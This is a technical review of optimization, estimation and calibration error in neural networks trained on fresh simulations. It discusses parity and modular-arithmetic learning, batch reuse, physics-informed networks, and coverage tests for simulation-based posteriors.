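Learning parity becomes feasible when the hidden subset is small. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on fresh batches to find $k$ relevant bits among $n$, with $n$ up to 30 and $k$ from 2 to 4. They tried 15 designs, from a single neuron with a wave-shaped $\sigma$ to hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one of four step sizes reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random starts. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$. No method that uses only noisy averages, as gradient descent essentially does, can avoid that kind of growth.

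For almost all designs, the error stayed at the level of guessing for most of the run and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues repeated one setup a million times and showed that training does not wander at random until it happens to find the subset. A random search would often succeed in the first few steps, but no run finished early. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples the run drew.

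The weights make progress before the loss shows it. Suppose the input has 31 bits, the hidden subset has four, and a neuron $\max(0, w \cdot x)$ starts with all 31 weights equal. While the network's output is still close to zero, the gradient for weight $i$ is proportional to the average of $h x_i$ over all inputs, with inputs that do not activate the neuron counted as zero. Here $h$ is the product of the four hidden bits. If bit $i$ is in the subset, it cancels from $h$, so $h x_i is a product of three bits and its average has size 0.0025. Otherwise $h x_i$ is a product of five bits and its average has size 0.0003. The weights on the four hidden bits therefore move about nine times as fast as the rest. The network's predictions become useful only once these weights stand out.

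A single example adds noise of about 0.7 to each of these averages, so it takes about 80,000 examples to reduce the noise to the size of the larger signal. A random subset of 31 bits would need about two billion examples. Only the first number fits into a normal run, but the two loss curves could look identical during the first 10,000 steps.

The number of steps grew faster with $n$ on larger problems than on small ones. With exact labels, solving linear equations is a fast alternative to training, but researchers believe that with even slightly noisy labels, every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$.

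### Arithmetic that fresh examples do not teach

Parity is designed to be hard, but Charton and Kempe found a similar failure on ordinary arithmetic. Networks trained on repeated examples did much better than those trained on fresh ones, both at finding greatest common divisors and at multiplying modulo 67.

As with parity, if a learner knows only the first number in a modular multiplication, and it is not a multiple of 67, every remainder is still about equally likely. Using one number correctly therefore barely reduces a network's loss until it also uses the other. The networks trained on fresh data always answered 0, the best constant answer. It is right about 3% of the time, because a product is a multiple of 67 whenever either factor is, and every other remainder occurs about half as often. A network that has learned only these frequencies has an excess log loss of about 4.2 nats, nearly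 all of it optimization error.

Here too, accuracy stayed flat, jumped to about 51%, stayed flat again and then jumped to 99%. Of the 25 networks trained on 50 million distinct examples, 22 made at least the first jump. Training for longer helped only the networks that saw repeated examples. With 100 million distinct examples, 1 of 19 networks had solved the task after a billion training examples and 5 of 19 after two billion.

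Repeating examples also let some smaller networks learn a third task, finding the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices. In earlier work by Charton, transformers needed 8 layers for 10 × 10 matrices, even with unlimited data. Charton and Kempe trained networks with 4 layers on up to 500 million examples. None of the networks trained on fresh examples learned the task, but 4 of the 30 trained on repeated examples reached 99% accuracy.

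The best amount of repetition depended on how long training lasted. On the divisor task, after 30 million examples, the networks trained on only 1 or 5 million distinct pairs were ahead, having learned 20 divisors against 13 for the others. The networks with 1 million pairs soon overfitted, those with 5 million levelled off later, and the networks with 25 million led from 450 million examples on.

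Mixing a small repeated set into fresh data avoids this trade-off. Charton and Kempe picked 50,000 pairs at random, drew a quarter of all training examples from them and generated the rest fresh. After 600 million examples, these networks predicted 67 divisors, compared with 25 for networks trained only on fresh data. Each repeated pair came up about 3,000 times, but the networks did not overfit because three quarters of the examples were new. On modular multiplication, when a quarter of the examples came from the repeated set, the best set size they tried was 2.5 million, and 15 of 26 networks solved the task.

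Replacing the repeated pairs with others after 10 to 100 uses did not improve the results, but each minibatch had to contain examples from both sets. When every minibatch came entirely from one set or the other, the networks never predicted more than 15 divisors and failed to learn multiplication at all.

A different optimizer did not close the gap. The table shows the number of divisors predicted by the best of five networks after 600 million examples:

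| | All fresh | 50 million distinct | 25 million distinct | Fresh with a repeated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 28 | 49 | 61 | 70 |
| Adam with weight decay | 30 | 56 | 61 | 70 |
| AdamW (a variant of weight decay) | 29 | 50 | 58 | 69 |
| Adam with dropout | 24 | 40 | 49 | 66 |

These variants differ only in regularization. On their own tasks, Liu and colleagues got networks trained on fresh data to catch up by tuning the step size and the initial weights of each layer, neither of which varies in this table. So the fresh-data networks here may have been stuck because of poor settings, rather than because the task cannot be learned from fresh data.

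A researcher could easily keep 50,000 simulations and draw a quarter of every minibatch from them, but using each noisy label 3,000 times could hurt calibration even if the average prediction improves.

### What a second step on the same batch adds

Theorists have worked out one mechanism by which repetition helps when the label depends on a single hidden direction. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, $\theta$ is an unknown direction of length 1, and the label is a function of $z = \theta \cdot x$, for example $y = z^3 - 3z$. A learner has about $d$ unknown numbers to find, so about $d$ examples should be enough in principle.

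Stochastic gradient descent on fresh data needs far more examples. It detects $\theta$ through correlations between the label and simple functions of $z$. This label has zero correlation with $z$, since $\mathbb{E}[z^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] = 3 - 3$, and zero correlation with $z^2$. The lowest-degree polynomial that correlates with the label has degree 3, and theorists call this degree the information exponent. A neuron's starting weights are almost perpendicular to $\theta$, with an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, and with exponent 3 the pull towards $\theta$ is proportional to the square of the overlap. One-pass training then needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, about 25 million for $d = 5{,}000$.

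Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, show what changes when a neuron $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ takes two steps on the same example. Start from $w = 0$ and keep only the part of the gradient that involves the label. The first step, with step size $\eta$, gives

$$w = \eta\,\sigma'(0)\, y\, x.$$

The weights now contain a copy of the input, scaled by its label. When the same input comes back, the neuron receives $w \cdot x = \eta\,\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|^2\, y$. Since $\|x\|^2$ is close to $d$ for every input, this is roughly a constant $c$ times the label. The second step therefore adds

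$$\eta\; y\,\sigma'(c\,y)\; x.$$

The label now enters through the nonlinear function $y\,\sigma'(cy)$, which for a suitable $\sigma$ contains terms in $y^2$ and $y^3$. The average of $yz$ is zero, but the average of $y^3 z$ is 324, so the second step, averaged over a batch, has a component along $\theta$. If the second step used a new example $x'$ instead, $w \cdot x'$ would be small and unrelated to the new label, and this component would vanish. A gradient on a used example is biased, as the running example showed earlier, and here the bias is useful because it supplies the component along $\theta$.

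Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, call this hidden progress because the first step does not bring the weights any closer to $\theta$. They prove that for a broad class of targets, two steps on a single batch of size proportional to $d$ are enough for the first layer to pick up the hidden directions. In their simulations, $d$ was 5,000 and the batch had 15,000 examples. With a label of the same shape as $z^3 - 3z$, repeating the batch gave a clear overlap with $\theta$ after two steps, while the network trained on new batches learned nothing.

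Repetition does not help with every target. If the label is $z^4 - 6z^2 + 3$, then $z$ and $-z$ give the same label, so no transformation of the label correlates with $z$. Neither method found the direction in a fixed number of steps.

A network that has found the direction may still predict poorly. Lee and colleagues prove that a small network trained on reused batches reaches a low population risk for any polynomial label with a number of examples proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof trains the layers one at a time and gives each neuron its own polynomial $\sigma$, which nobody does in practice. But in an experiment with 1,024 ordinary neurons and a degree-3 label, repeated gradient steps on one batch reached a low test error with roughly $d$ examples, while one-pass training had not begun to find the direction after more than $d^2$.

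The theory also suggests a remedy that keeps every example fresh. The difficulty comes from using each example only once with a squared loss on the raw label. If the network learned to predict $y^3$ instead, one pass over about $d$ examples could find the direction, because $y^3$ correlates directly with $z$. Log loss may already help, because when a network outputs a variance as well as a mean, its gradient involves $y^2$, which correlates with $z^2$. By the same theory, such a network should find the direction in about $d \log d$ steps instead of $d^2$.

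This mechanism probably does not fully explain Charton and Kempe's results. In the theory, the second step comes immediately after the first. But in their mixture for the divisor task, a repeated pair came back only once in every 200,000 examples, or about 3,000 steps later, when the weights had already changed many times.

### Networks that solve differential equations

Physics-informed neural networks are another use in which generating examples takes almost no computation, and their labels contain no noise. The network takes a point in space or time and approximates the solution of a differential equation there. The loss is the average squared amount by which the output violates the equation at a set of points, plus penalties at the boundary. The points can be redrawn at any time during training. At the exact solution the loss is zero at every point, so gradient noise disappears there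 and a constant step size does not cause a floor.

The shape of the loss often slows these networks down. Suppose we solve $u'' = f$ with a sum of waves $\sin(kx)$ for $k$ from 1 to 30. An error in the coefficient of $\sin(kx)$ causes an error $k^2$ times as large in $u''$, so its contribution to the squared loss grows as $k^4$. The loss is therefore 810,000 times more curved along the coefficient for $k = 30$ than along the one for $k = 1$. Gradient descent has to use a step small enough for the $k = 30$ wave, and after 50,000 such steps 94% of the error in the $k = 1$ wave remains. Redrawing the points doesn't help, because the loss averaged over all points has this same curvature.

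Quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from the way gradients change between steps and rescale the steps accordingly. Assumpção, Brevis and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Black Hole Puncture Initial Data with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, used one to compute the starting state for simulations of two black holes. Every network had four hidden layers of 40 neurons. Training began with Adam and then switched to the quasi-Newton method, called self-scaled Broyden. The errors below are relative to a reference solution:

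| Problem | Adam steps | Error after Adam | Further quasi-Newton steps | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional test | 1,500 | 0.1 to 1 | up to 10,000 | about $10^{-6}$ |
| Black holes, symmetric about an axis | 1,500 | about 1 | up to 50,000 | about $10^{-8}$ |
| Black holes, fully three-dimensional | 10,000 | about 1 | 100,000 | a few times $10^{-5}$ |

An error of 1 is as bad as always predicting zero. In the first two problems, the switch changed neither the architecture nor the points. The network class therefore already contained an excellent solution, and nearly all of the error left after Adam was optimization error.

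The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the optimizer, because the quasi-Newton stage ran for many more steps and Assumpção and colleagues did not run Adam for equally long. They do report that a longer Adam stage did not necessarily shorten the quasi-Newton stage after it. Another group had earlier used only Adam on a similar black-hole problem, with randomly placed points and an approximate solution built into the network, and still had an error of about 9%.

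Their points also lay on a fixed grid. A quasi-Newton method estimates curvature by comparing successive gradients, so if the points change at every step, the differences this causes are counted as curvature. The method therefore works best if the points stay fixed for a while, but fixed points introduce estimation error. In the axisymmetric problem, refining the grid from 80 to 380 points in each direction reduced the final error from about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$. A compromise is to redraw the points occasionally and restart the curvature estimate. The three-dimensional run changed its points once, halfway through the quasi-Newton steps, to place more of them near the black holes. Its error fell from just under $10^{-3}$ to a few times $10^{-5}$, though some of that may be due to the extra 50,000 steps.

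Optimization error can also hide the benefit of a larger network. Hao (2026), in *Quantitative Sobolev Approximation Bounds for Neural Operators*, trained networks to map the initial state of a simple fluid model, Burgers' equation, to its state at a later time. Approximation theory predicted that the error would fall in inverse proportion to the number of weights. In the experiments, it fell only as the number of weights to the power −0.19, so ten times as many weights reduced the error by a factor of about 1.5. Hao attributes the difference mainly to optimization and the choice of architecture. Long training runs lowered the best error from about $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$, which supports this explanation. At the fitted rate, a larger network would need tens of billions of times as many weights to achieve the same improvement.

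A very precise optimizer helps less when the labels are noisy, as they are for most scientific simulators. The black-hole networks have about 5,000 weights. If a network of that size learned from a million noisy simulations, its estimation error would be roughly 0.005 times the noise variance. Reducing the optimization error to $10^{-8}$ would then make no visible difference. The quasi-Newton method would also have to estimate curvature from gradients whose noise never dies out. With noisy labels, it makes more sense to reduce the step size, train for longer and check that the run is not on a plateau.

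## What a low excess risk guarantees about a predicted posterior

Researchers who train with log loss on fresh simulations want a posterior they can use for a particular dataset. Chan and colleagues write that simulation-on-the-fly guarantees calibrated posteriors if the optimization error is small. They define a network as calibrated if the true posterior probability of an event averages $q$ over all datasets for which the network assigns that event probability $q$.

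A network with zero excess risk returns the exact posterior and is therefore calibrated. Real networks always have some excess risk, so it matters how much miscalibration a given excess risk allows.

### Calibration error as a part of excess risk

Under log loss, the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior $p$ to the network's distribution $q$, averaged over simulated datasets. Group together all datasets for which the network returns the same $q$, and write $c$ for the average of their true posteriors. A calibrated network has $c = q$ in every group. Since $\log(p/q) = \log(p/c) + \log(c/q)$, and the posteriors in a group average to $c$,

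$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,q)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,c)]}_{\text{lost information}}.$$

Information is lost when the network gives the same answer to datasets that have different posteriors. This loss and the calibration error add up to the excess risk, and neither can be negative, so the calibration error is at most the excess risk. Chan and colleagues are right to this extent, because a network with a very low excess log loss cannot be badly calibrated on average.

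Suppose the excess risk, which is the average divergence over simulated datasets, is 0.01 nats. If more than 10% of datasets had a divergence above 0.1 nats, those datasets alone would bring the average above 0.01. So at most 10% exceed 0.1 nats and, by the same argument (Markov's inequality), at most 1% exceed 1 nat.

Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into probabilities. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, and it is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The square root is concave, so the average distance is at most

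$$\sqrt{0.01/2} \approx 0.07.$$

Averaged over simulated datasets, the network's probability for any event is therefore within about 7 percentage points of the true one.

For credible intervals there is a tighter limit. Suppose the network reports an interval to which it gives 95% probability, and let $s$ be the share of simulated parameters that actually fall inside. Only two outcomes matter here, inside and outside, and neither merging outcomes nor averaging over datasets can increase the divergence. Therefore

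$$s\log\frac{s}{0.95} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{0.05} \le 0.01,$$

which holds only if $s$ is between 91.6% and 97.8%.

For a normal posterior, an excess risk of 0.01 nats corresponds roughly to either a predicted standard deviation that is 9% too small or a predicted mean that is off by 0.14 standard deviations. The error in the standard deviation would lower the coverage of a 95% interval to 92.5%. Applying these figures requires knowing the excess risk, which is hard to estimate.

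### The global minimum in Chan and colleagues' proof

Chan and colleagues' Proposition 1 uses the same Markov step. They assume that training converges to a global minimum. The universal approximation theorem then lets them choose a network size and a number of simulations for which the average divergence is below any given $\varepsilon$. The proposition concludes that for any tolerance $\delta$, the divergence on a dataset from the simulator is below $\delta$ with probability at least

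$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

The assumption that training finds a global minimum is strong. Fresh data do not ensure it, as the failures on parity and modular arithmetic show. The proposition describes the best weights the architecture allows, which may differ from the weights that training returns. Markov's inequality does not require a global minimum and applies to any network, provided $\varepsilon$ is that network's actual excess risk, including its optimization error.

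A corollary extends the result to every dataset when the data are discrete. If the average divergence is below $\varepsilon$, the divergence on a dataset $x$ is below $\varepsilon / \mathbb{P}(x)$, so it converges to zero for all datasets at once as the network and the number of simulations grow. For any finite network, this bound guarantees very little about rare datasets. The hotspot network's input is a table of zeros and ones with 198 rows and 20 columns. There are more than $10^{800}$ such tables, even when tables that differ only in row order count as one. The least likely table has a probability below $10^{-800}$, so guaranteeing a divergence under 0.1 on every table would require an average divergence below $10^{-801}$.

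### Calibrated networks that have learned nothing

A low excess risk implies good calibration, but the converse is false. A network that ignores its input and always returns the prior is perfectly calibrated. For example, if the simulator puts a hotspot in half of all windows, a network that always answers 50% is calibrated but can't tell which windows contain a hotspot.

The running example, with $\theta$ from $N(0,1)$ and $x$ from $N(\theta,1)$, makes it possible to compare several imperfect networks exactly. The last three columns are in nats:

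| Network returns | Share of $\theta$ inside the 95% interval | Calibration error | Lost information | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N(x/2, \tfrac12)$, the posterior | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $N(0,1)$, the prior | 95% | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| $N(x,1)$ | 95% | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| $N(x/2, 1)$, too wide | 99.4% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| $N(x/2, \tfrac14)$, too narrow | 83% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The two networks with the wrong interval coverage are much closer to the posterior than the prior is. The network that returns $N(x,1)$ has perfect coverage, because $x$ differs from $\theta$ by noise of variance 1, but it ignores the prior and is miscalibrated by Chan and colleagues' definition. At $x = 2$ it gives a 97.7% probability that $\theta$ is positive, when the correct value is 92.1%. So correct coverage is a weaker property than calibration, which is weaker than accuracy.

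Training can leave the predicted posterior near the prior even when the researcher makes no mistake. Olischläger and colleagues describe how this happens when a summary network passes a compressed dataset to an inference network. If part of the summary carries no information about some parameter, the inference network learns to ignore that part and returns the prior for the parameter. The gradient that could make this part informative is proportional to the inference network's response to it, which is now zero. The weights are at a saddle point, and gradient descent leaves it only slowly. The intervals for the neglected parameter still have correct coverage. As a remedy, Olischläger and colleagues add a loss that trains some of the summary numbers to predict the posterior mean directly.

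### Testing coverage

Researchers check calibration with simulated data, for which they know the true parameter. The simplest method is an expected coverage test:

1. Draw a few thousand new pairs $(\theta, x)$ from the prior and the simulator.
2. For each $x$, find the smallest region to which the network gives, say, 95% probability.
3. Count how often the region contains the $\theta$ that produced $x$, and repeat for other levels.

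With 5,000 pairs, the measured coverage at the 95% level has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The network is overconfident if coverage is below the stated level and underconfident if coverage is above it.

Simulation-based calibration uses ranks instead of regions. The rank for a simulated pair is the number of samples from the network's posterior that are smaller than the true $\theta$. Radev, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) explain in *JANA* that exact posteriors have correct coverage at every level when the simulator also generates the test data, which makes all ranks equally likely. If the network is overconfident, the lowest and highest ranks occur too often. For the network in the table that returns $N(x/2, \tfrac14)$, about 24% of the ranks fall in the outermost 10% of the possible range.

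Both tests take little compute with an amortized network, which needs no retraining for each simulated dataset. Dax and colleagues point out that passing them is necessary but not sufficient for a correct posterior, even with a single parameter. The tests average over observations, so intervals that are too wide for some datasets can make up for intervals that are too narrow for others. A network that returns the prior for every dataset also passes both tests.

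Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP) is a newer and more sensitive test. It places a reference point $r$ in parameter space, draws a ball around $r$ with the true parameter on its edge, and computes the probability that the network gives to the ball. Over many simulations these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the network that returns $N(x,1)$, they average 0.30 instead of 0.50 when $r = 0$, so TARP detects an error that the rank test misses. A network that always returns the prior passes for every reference point chosen independently of the data. It fails if the reference point depends on the data, and with $r = x$ the average is again 0.30.

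### Overconfidence in practice

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested the coverage of the field's main algorithms on seven problems, including a queue, an epidemic on a grid, stellar streams and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. They trained on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations and, for the amortized methods, measured coverage on at least 5,000 new ones. Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was usually worst with few simulations, but many simulations did not guarantee adequate coverage.

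Hermans and colleagues made 100 passes over each fixed training set, so these results do not test training on fresh simulations. Using each simulation only once should remove overconfidence that comes from memorizing labels, which is consistent with the better calibration of Chan and colleagues' fresh-data network. Overconfidence can remain if the output family is unsuitable or training is unfinished.

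Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence is worse for science than underconfidence. An interval that is too narrow can exclude the true value of a physical constant and misdirect research, while one that is too wide only fails to exclude some wrong values. Log loss penalizes overconfidence only somewhat more than underconfidence. In the running example, halving the variance raises the expected loss by 0.15 nats, and doubling it raises the loss by 0.10.

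They found that averaging the posteriors of five independently trained networks raised coverage on every problem, though sometimes not enough. Another remedy is to relabel the intervals after training. The 99.4% interval of the network that returns $N(x/2,\tfrac14)$ covers 95% of the true parameters, so the researcher can report it as the 95% interval. This corrects the average coverage but adds no information.

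Delaunoy's later thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2024), develops a penalty called balancing, which pushes networks towards calibrated or underconfident posteriors during training. When a slow simulator limits the number of simulations, the thesis instead uses Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights. Olischläger and colleagues object that the prior satisfies the balancing penalty exactly, so the penalty cannot distinguish a good posterior from the prior.

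Networks can also pass the standard tests and still produce posteriors that are too wide. Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, estimated a number that measures how far the density fluctuations of the early universe departed from a normal distribution. They trained and validated their networks on 1,000 simulations with values from −300 to 300, and the networks passed both simulation-based calibration and TARP. They then compared the networks' posteriors for 1,000 other simulations, all with a true value of zero, with posteriors from a conventional likelihood. When the networks received two summaries of the matter distribution together, their posteriors were often too wide, and sometimes wider than with either summary alone. Exact posteriors would be at least as narrow with both summaries as with either one, on average over the simulator.

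Part of the difference could come from the conventional likelihood's assumption that the summaries are normally distributed. Alokda and colleagues still found discrepancies, though smaller ones, for the summary where this assumption is best justified. With only 1,000 simulations, a sizeable estimation error is also likely.

A test at one fixed parameter value needs such a comparison, because even the exact posterior's 95% interval generally does not have 95% coverage there. In the running example, the exact interval contains $\theta$ 99.4% of the time when $\theta = 0$ and 78% of the time when $\theta = 2$. Its coverage is 95% on average over the prior, which is all that Bayesian calibration guarantees.

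### Observations that the simulator rarely produces

Excess risk is an average over the simulator's distribution, so it can be very low even when errors on rare observations are large. Suppose a network in the running example returns the exact posterior when $|x| \le 4$, but treats any $x > 4$ as 4 and any $x < -4$ as −4. Only 0.47% of simulated observations lie outside that range, and the excess risk is 0.0004 nats, 25 times smaller than in the earlier calculation. But the divergence is 1 nat at $x = 6$ and 4 nats at $x = 8$. The network's 95% interval at $x = 8$ contains the true parameter only 19% of the time.

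Coverage tests would hardly detect this, since they also give these observations a weight of 0.47%. More fresh simulations help, but slowly. A million simulations include fewer than 5,000 observations beyond 4 in absolute value, and only about 20 beyond 6.

*Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) reports experiments with two million training observations and four test observations, and measures how far each lay from the centre of the training data. One test observation, generated from a sine curve, was almost three times as far out as the median, and only 0.12% of the training observations, about 2,400, were farther. The network's posterior was a less efficient starting point for exact sampling for this observation. It worked best for an observation generated from a piecewise constant function. The prior would never generate such a function, but the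 observation itself was typical, and this mattered more than whether its parameters were typical.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration in networks that predict missing labels in tables. The paper compared one such network with a slow sampling algorithm that approximates the exact answer. With at least 1,024 labelled rows, the 10% of inputs with the largest divergence accounted for over 80% of the total divergence. The network was almost perfectly calibrated on average, so a calibration test would have given little sign of these errors.

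One can also test calibration near the dataset of interest. *Posterior SBC* (2025) describes a version of simulation-based calibration that uses the posterior for the real observation as the new prior. It draws parameters from that posterior, simulates further datasets that resemble the real one, and checks the ranks on those. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) notes that how best to adjust intervals with such information is still an open question.

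### Data that the simulator cannot produce

So far we have assumed that the real data are drawn from the simulator. If they are not, even a network with zero excess risk can give a misleading posterior. Suppose the real noise in the running example has variance 4, while the simulator uses variance 1. The network returns the simulator's exact posterior, $N(x/2,\tfrac12)$, and passes every test on simulated data. On real data, its 95% intervals contain $\theta$ only 78% of the time.

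Radev and colleagues describe the guarantee as self-consistency in a "small world", because training averages over simulated data rather than the distribution of real data. Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) pointed out in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* that the studies establishing the accuracy of neural methods had considered only simulators that match the data.

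A wrong simulator can cause a further error in an amortized network. A conventional sampling algorithm run on the real data still targets the posterior of the assumed model. According to Kühmichel and colleagues, a network can deviate from that posterior because the real data may be unlike anything in its training. Its output then depends on how the architecture extrapolates and may not correspond to any Bayesian update.

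Software such as BayesFlow therefore checks whether the summary of the real data looks typical among the summaries of simulated data. This works well for clearly unusual data. But in the example with too much noise, 78% of real observations fall inside the range that contains 95% of simulated ones, so a single observation reveals little about the mismatch. A large collection of observations would show that their variance is 5 instead of 2.

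Knowing that the real data differ from the simulated data is not enough to correct the predicted posterior. If the observations have variance 5, the noise may have variance 4 and the prior may be right, and then the posterior mean should be $x/5$. But the noise could equally have variance 1 and the parameters variance 4, and then the posterior mean should be $4x/5$. Observations without known parameters cannot distinguish these cases, however many there are.

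O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, resolve the ambiguity by assumption. They keep the simulator and the prior, and fit an extra layer of noise between the simulator's output and the real observations. The method improved calibration on their benchmarks, but it depends on whether the extra noise can explain the mismatch. Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*, use a small set of real measurements with known parameters. In the example, these would quickly show whether $x/5$ or $4x/5$ is right. O'Callaghan and colleagues note that in many applications nobody has such measurements.

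### Five sources of error on real data

Hülskamp and colleagues give an exact account of these errors for prior-data fitted networks. In their setting, a task is a distribution that generates the rows and labels of a table, and the prior is the distribution over tasks and table sizes used to generate the training tables. The network receives some labelled rows, called the context, and predicts the label of another row. The best predictor is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages over all tasks that could have produced the context.

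They compare the network's log loss on real tasks, $R_{\text{real}}(q)$, with the loss $H_{\text{real}}$ of an oracle that knows each task exactly. If $\lambda$ is the share of real cases that the training prior can generate, then

$$R_{\text{real}}(q) - H_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{P}_{\text{coverage}} + \lambda\,\big[\underbrace{A}_{\text{amortization}} + \underbrace{C}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{\Gamma}_{\text{transport}}\big] + (1-\lambda)\underbrace{O}_{\text{off-support}}.$$

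Coverage error is the divergence from each real task to the closest task that the prior can generate, and is unrelated to the coverage of intervals. It measures only differences in how labels depend on the inputs, so unusual inputs alone do not increase it.

Amortization error is the excess risk on the training distribution, so it is the sum of the approximation, estimation and optimization errors.

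Context error comes from having a limited number of labelled rows. Even the exact posterior predictive distribution has this error, because a small table leaves some doubt about the task.

Transport error arises when real tasks are possible under the prior but occur with different frequencies than in training. It is positive if the tasks on which the network does badly are more common in reality, and negative if they are rarer.

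Off-support error applies to cases that have zero probability under the prior, including tables larger than any in training. It measures the network's loss relative to that of the closest possible task's own distribution, and it is negative if the network's loss is lower.

The running example can be turned into such a problem. Each task is a number $\theta$ from $N(0,1)$, the context is one measurement $x$ with noise of variance 1, and the network predicts the next measurement. The exact answer is $N(x/2, \tfrac32)$. The table gives the errors, in nats, of a perfect network that returns this answer on three kinds of real task:

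| Real tasks | Coverage | Amortization | Context | Transport | Off-support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | none | 0.20 |
| $\theta$ always close to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | none | 0.45 |
| Noise variance 4 instead of 1 | 0.81 | none | none | none | −0.05 | 0.76 |

When the noise variance is 4, the prior cannot generate any of the tasks, so $\lambda$ is zero and the terms in the square bracket drop out. The off-support error is slightly negative because the network's wide prediction happens to suit the noisier measurements.

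More simulations from the same prior cannot improve any of these totals, because the network is already perfect. For an imperfect network, they reduce the amortization error, mainly its estimation component. Transport and off-support error also depend on the network, so further training may change them, but nothing in the training loss pushes them down. Collecting more real rows reduces the context error, which falls from 0.20 to 0.04 with 10 measurements instead of one. Reducing the coverage error requires a prior that can generate the real tasks, such as one that varies the noise.

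Hülskamp and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar inputs by multiplying the features in their test tables by 1.5, 2 or 3, while drawing the labels by the same rules as in training. The coverage error was therefore zero, and the posterior predictive distribution from training was still correct. With 64 or more labelled rows, the network's loss rose further above the sampling algorithm's as the scaling factor increased. At 4,096 rows, the choice of table sizes during training had a clear effect on the scaled inputs, though it had made little difference on ordinary ones.

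## Measuring the three errors in a trained network

Hülskamp and colleagues list five errors for real data. Training directly targets only one of them, the amortization error, which is the excess risk on simulated data. A larger network reduces its approximation part, more simulations reduce its estimation part, and better training reduces its optimization part. A researcher would need the population risks of the best network in the class and of the empirical risk minimizer to know which remedy to try, but nobody can find either for a network of realistic size. With a simulator, researchers can still measure the population risk of any network they have trained, and they can infer much about the three errors by comparing these risks.

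### Bounds from fresh simulations

One easy comparison is between the loss on reused examples and the loss on fresh ones. If $g$ is the best network in the class, the earlier argument about estimation error gives

$$R(\hat f) - R(g) \le \big[R(\hat f) - \hat R_n(\hat f)\big] + \big[\hat R_n(g) - R(g)\big].$$

The best network does not depend on the training examples, so its bracket averages to zero. The average estimation error is therefore at most the average generalization gap of the minimizer. In the running example, the minimizer for 100 training pairs has an average loss of 0.495 on those pairs and 0.505 on fresh ones, so the gap is 0.010, twice the estimation error of 0.005.

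Rödder and colleagues confirmed that the best network from their architecture search had almost the same risk on the training data as on new data. The inequality applies only to the minimizer. A small gap between the two risks also does not show that the approximation and optimization errors are small, since even a network that ignores its input has almost no gap.

Comparing two networks takes far fewer simulations if both are evaluated on the same ones, because most of the noise in the loss comes from the labels and cancels in the difference. In the running example, measuring the risk of one predictor to within 0.0025 took 80,000 pairs, while measuring the difference in risk between the predictors with slopes 0.55 and 0.5 to the same precision takes about 1,600.

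Such comparisons also give an upper bound on approximation error, because the best network in the class is at least as good as any network that training has found. If one random start ends with a risk of 0.52 and another with 0.50, then at least 0.02 of the first network's excess risk is not approximation error. In the same way, a few successful runs on Charton and Kempe's multiplication task were enough to show that the other runs failed because of training. The researcher has to measure the best run's risk on simulations that were not used to choose it.

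### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can also change the data, the network or the random seed and see whether the risk falls. Most changes affect more than one error:

| Change | Error it is meant to lower | Other errors it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| More distinct simulations, same number of steps | Estimation | Optimization |
| More steps, all on fresh simulations | Optimization | Estimation |
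| Larger network, same simulations | Approximation | Estimation and optimization |
| Averaging networks from several seeds | Random part of estimation and optimization | Approximation, since the average may lie outside the class |

*Learning Moment Maps for Continuous-Time Markov Chains under Monte Carlo Noise* (2026) trained many networks to predict the mean and covariance of a random process from its parameters, using simulation averages as noisy labels. The test error fell consistently as the simulation budget grew by several orders of magnitude. At the same budget, the error also varied with how many distinct parameter values the simulations covered.

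A lack of improvement with more simulations is harder to interpret. In *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models* (2026), raising the number of simulations to 100,000 did not consistently bring the networks' posteriors closer to those from a conventional sampling algorithm. The estimation error may already have been small, or differences between repeated runs may have hidden an improvement. For the longest series, 201 days, however, a configuration with 100,000 simulations gave the most stable agreement across repeated runs.

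### Problems with a known answer

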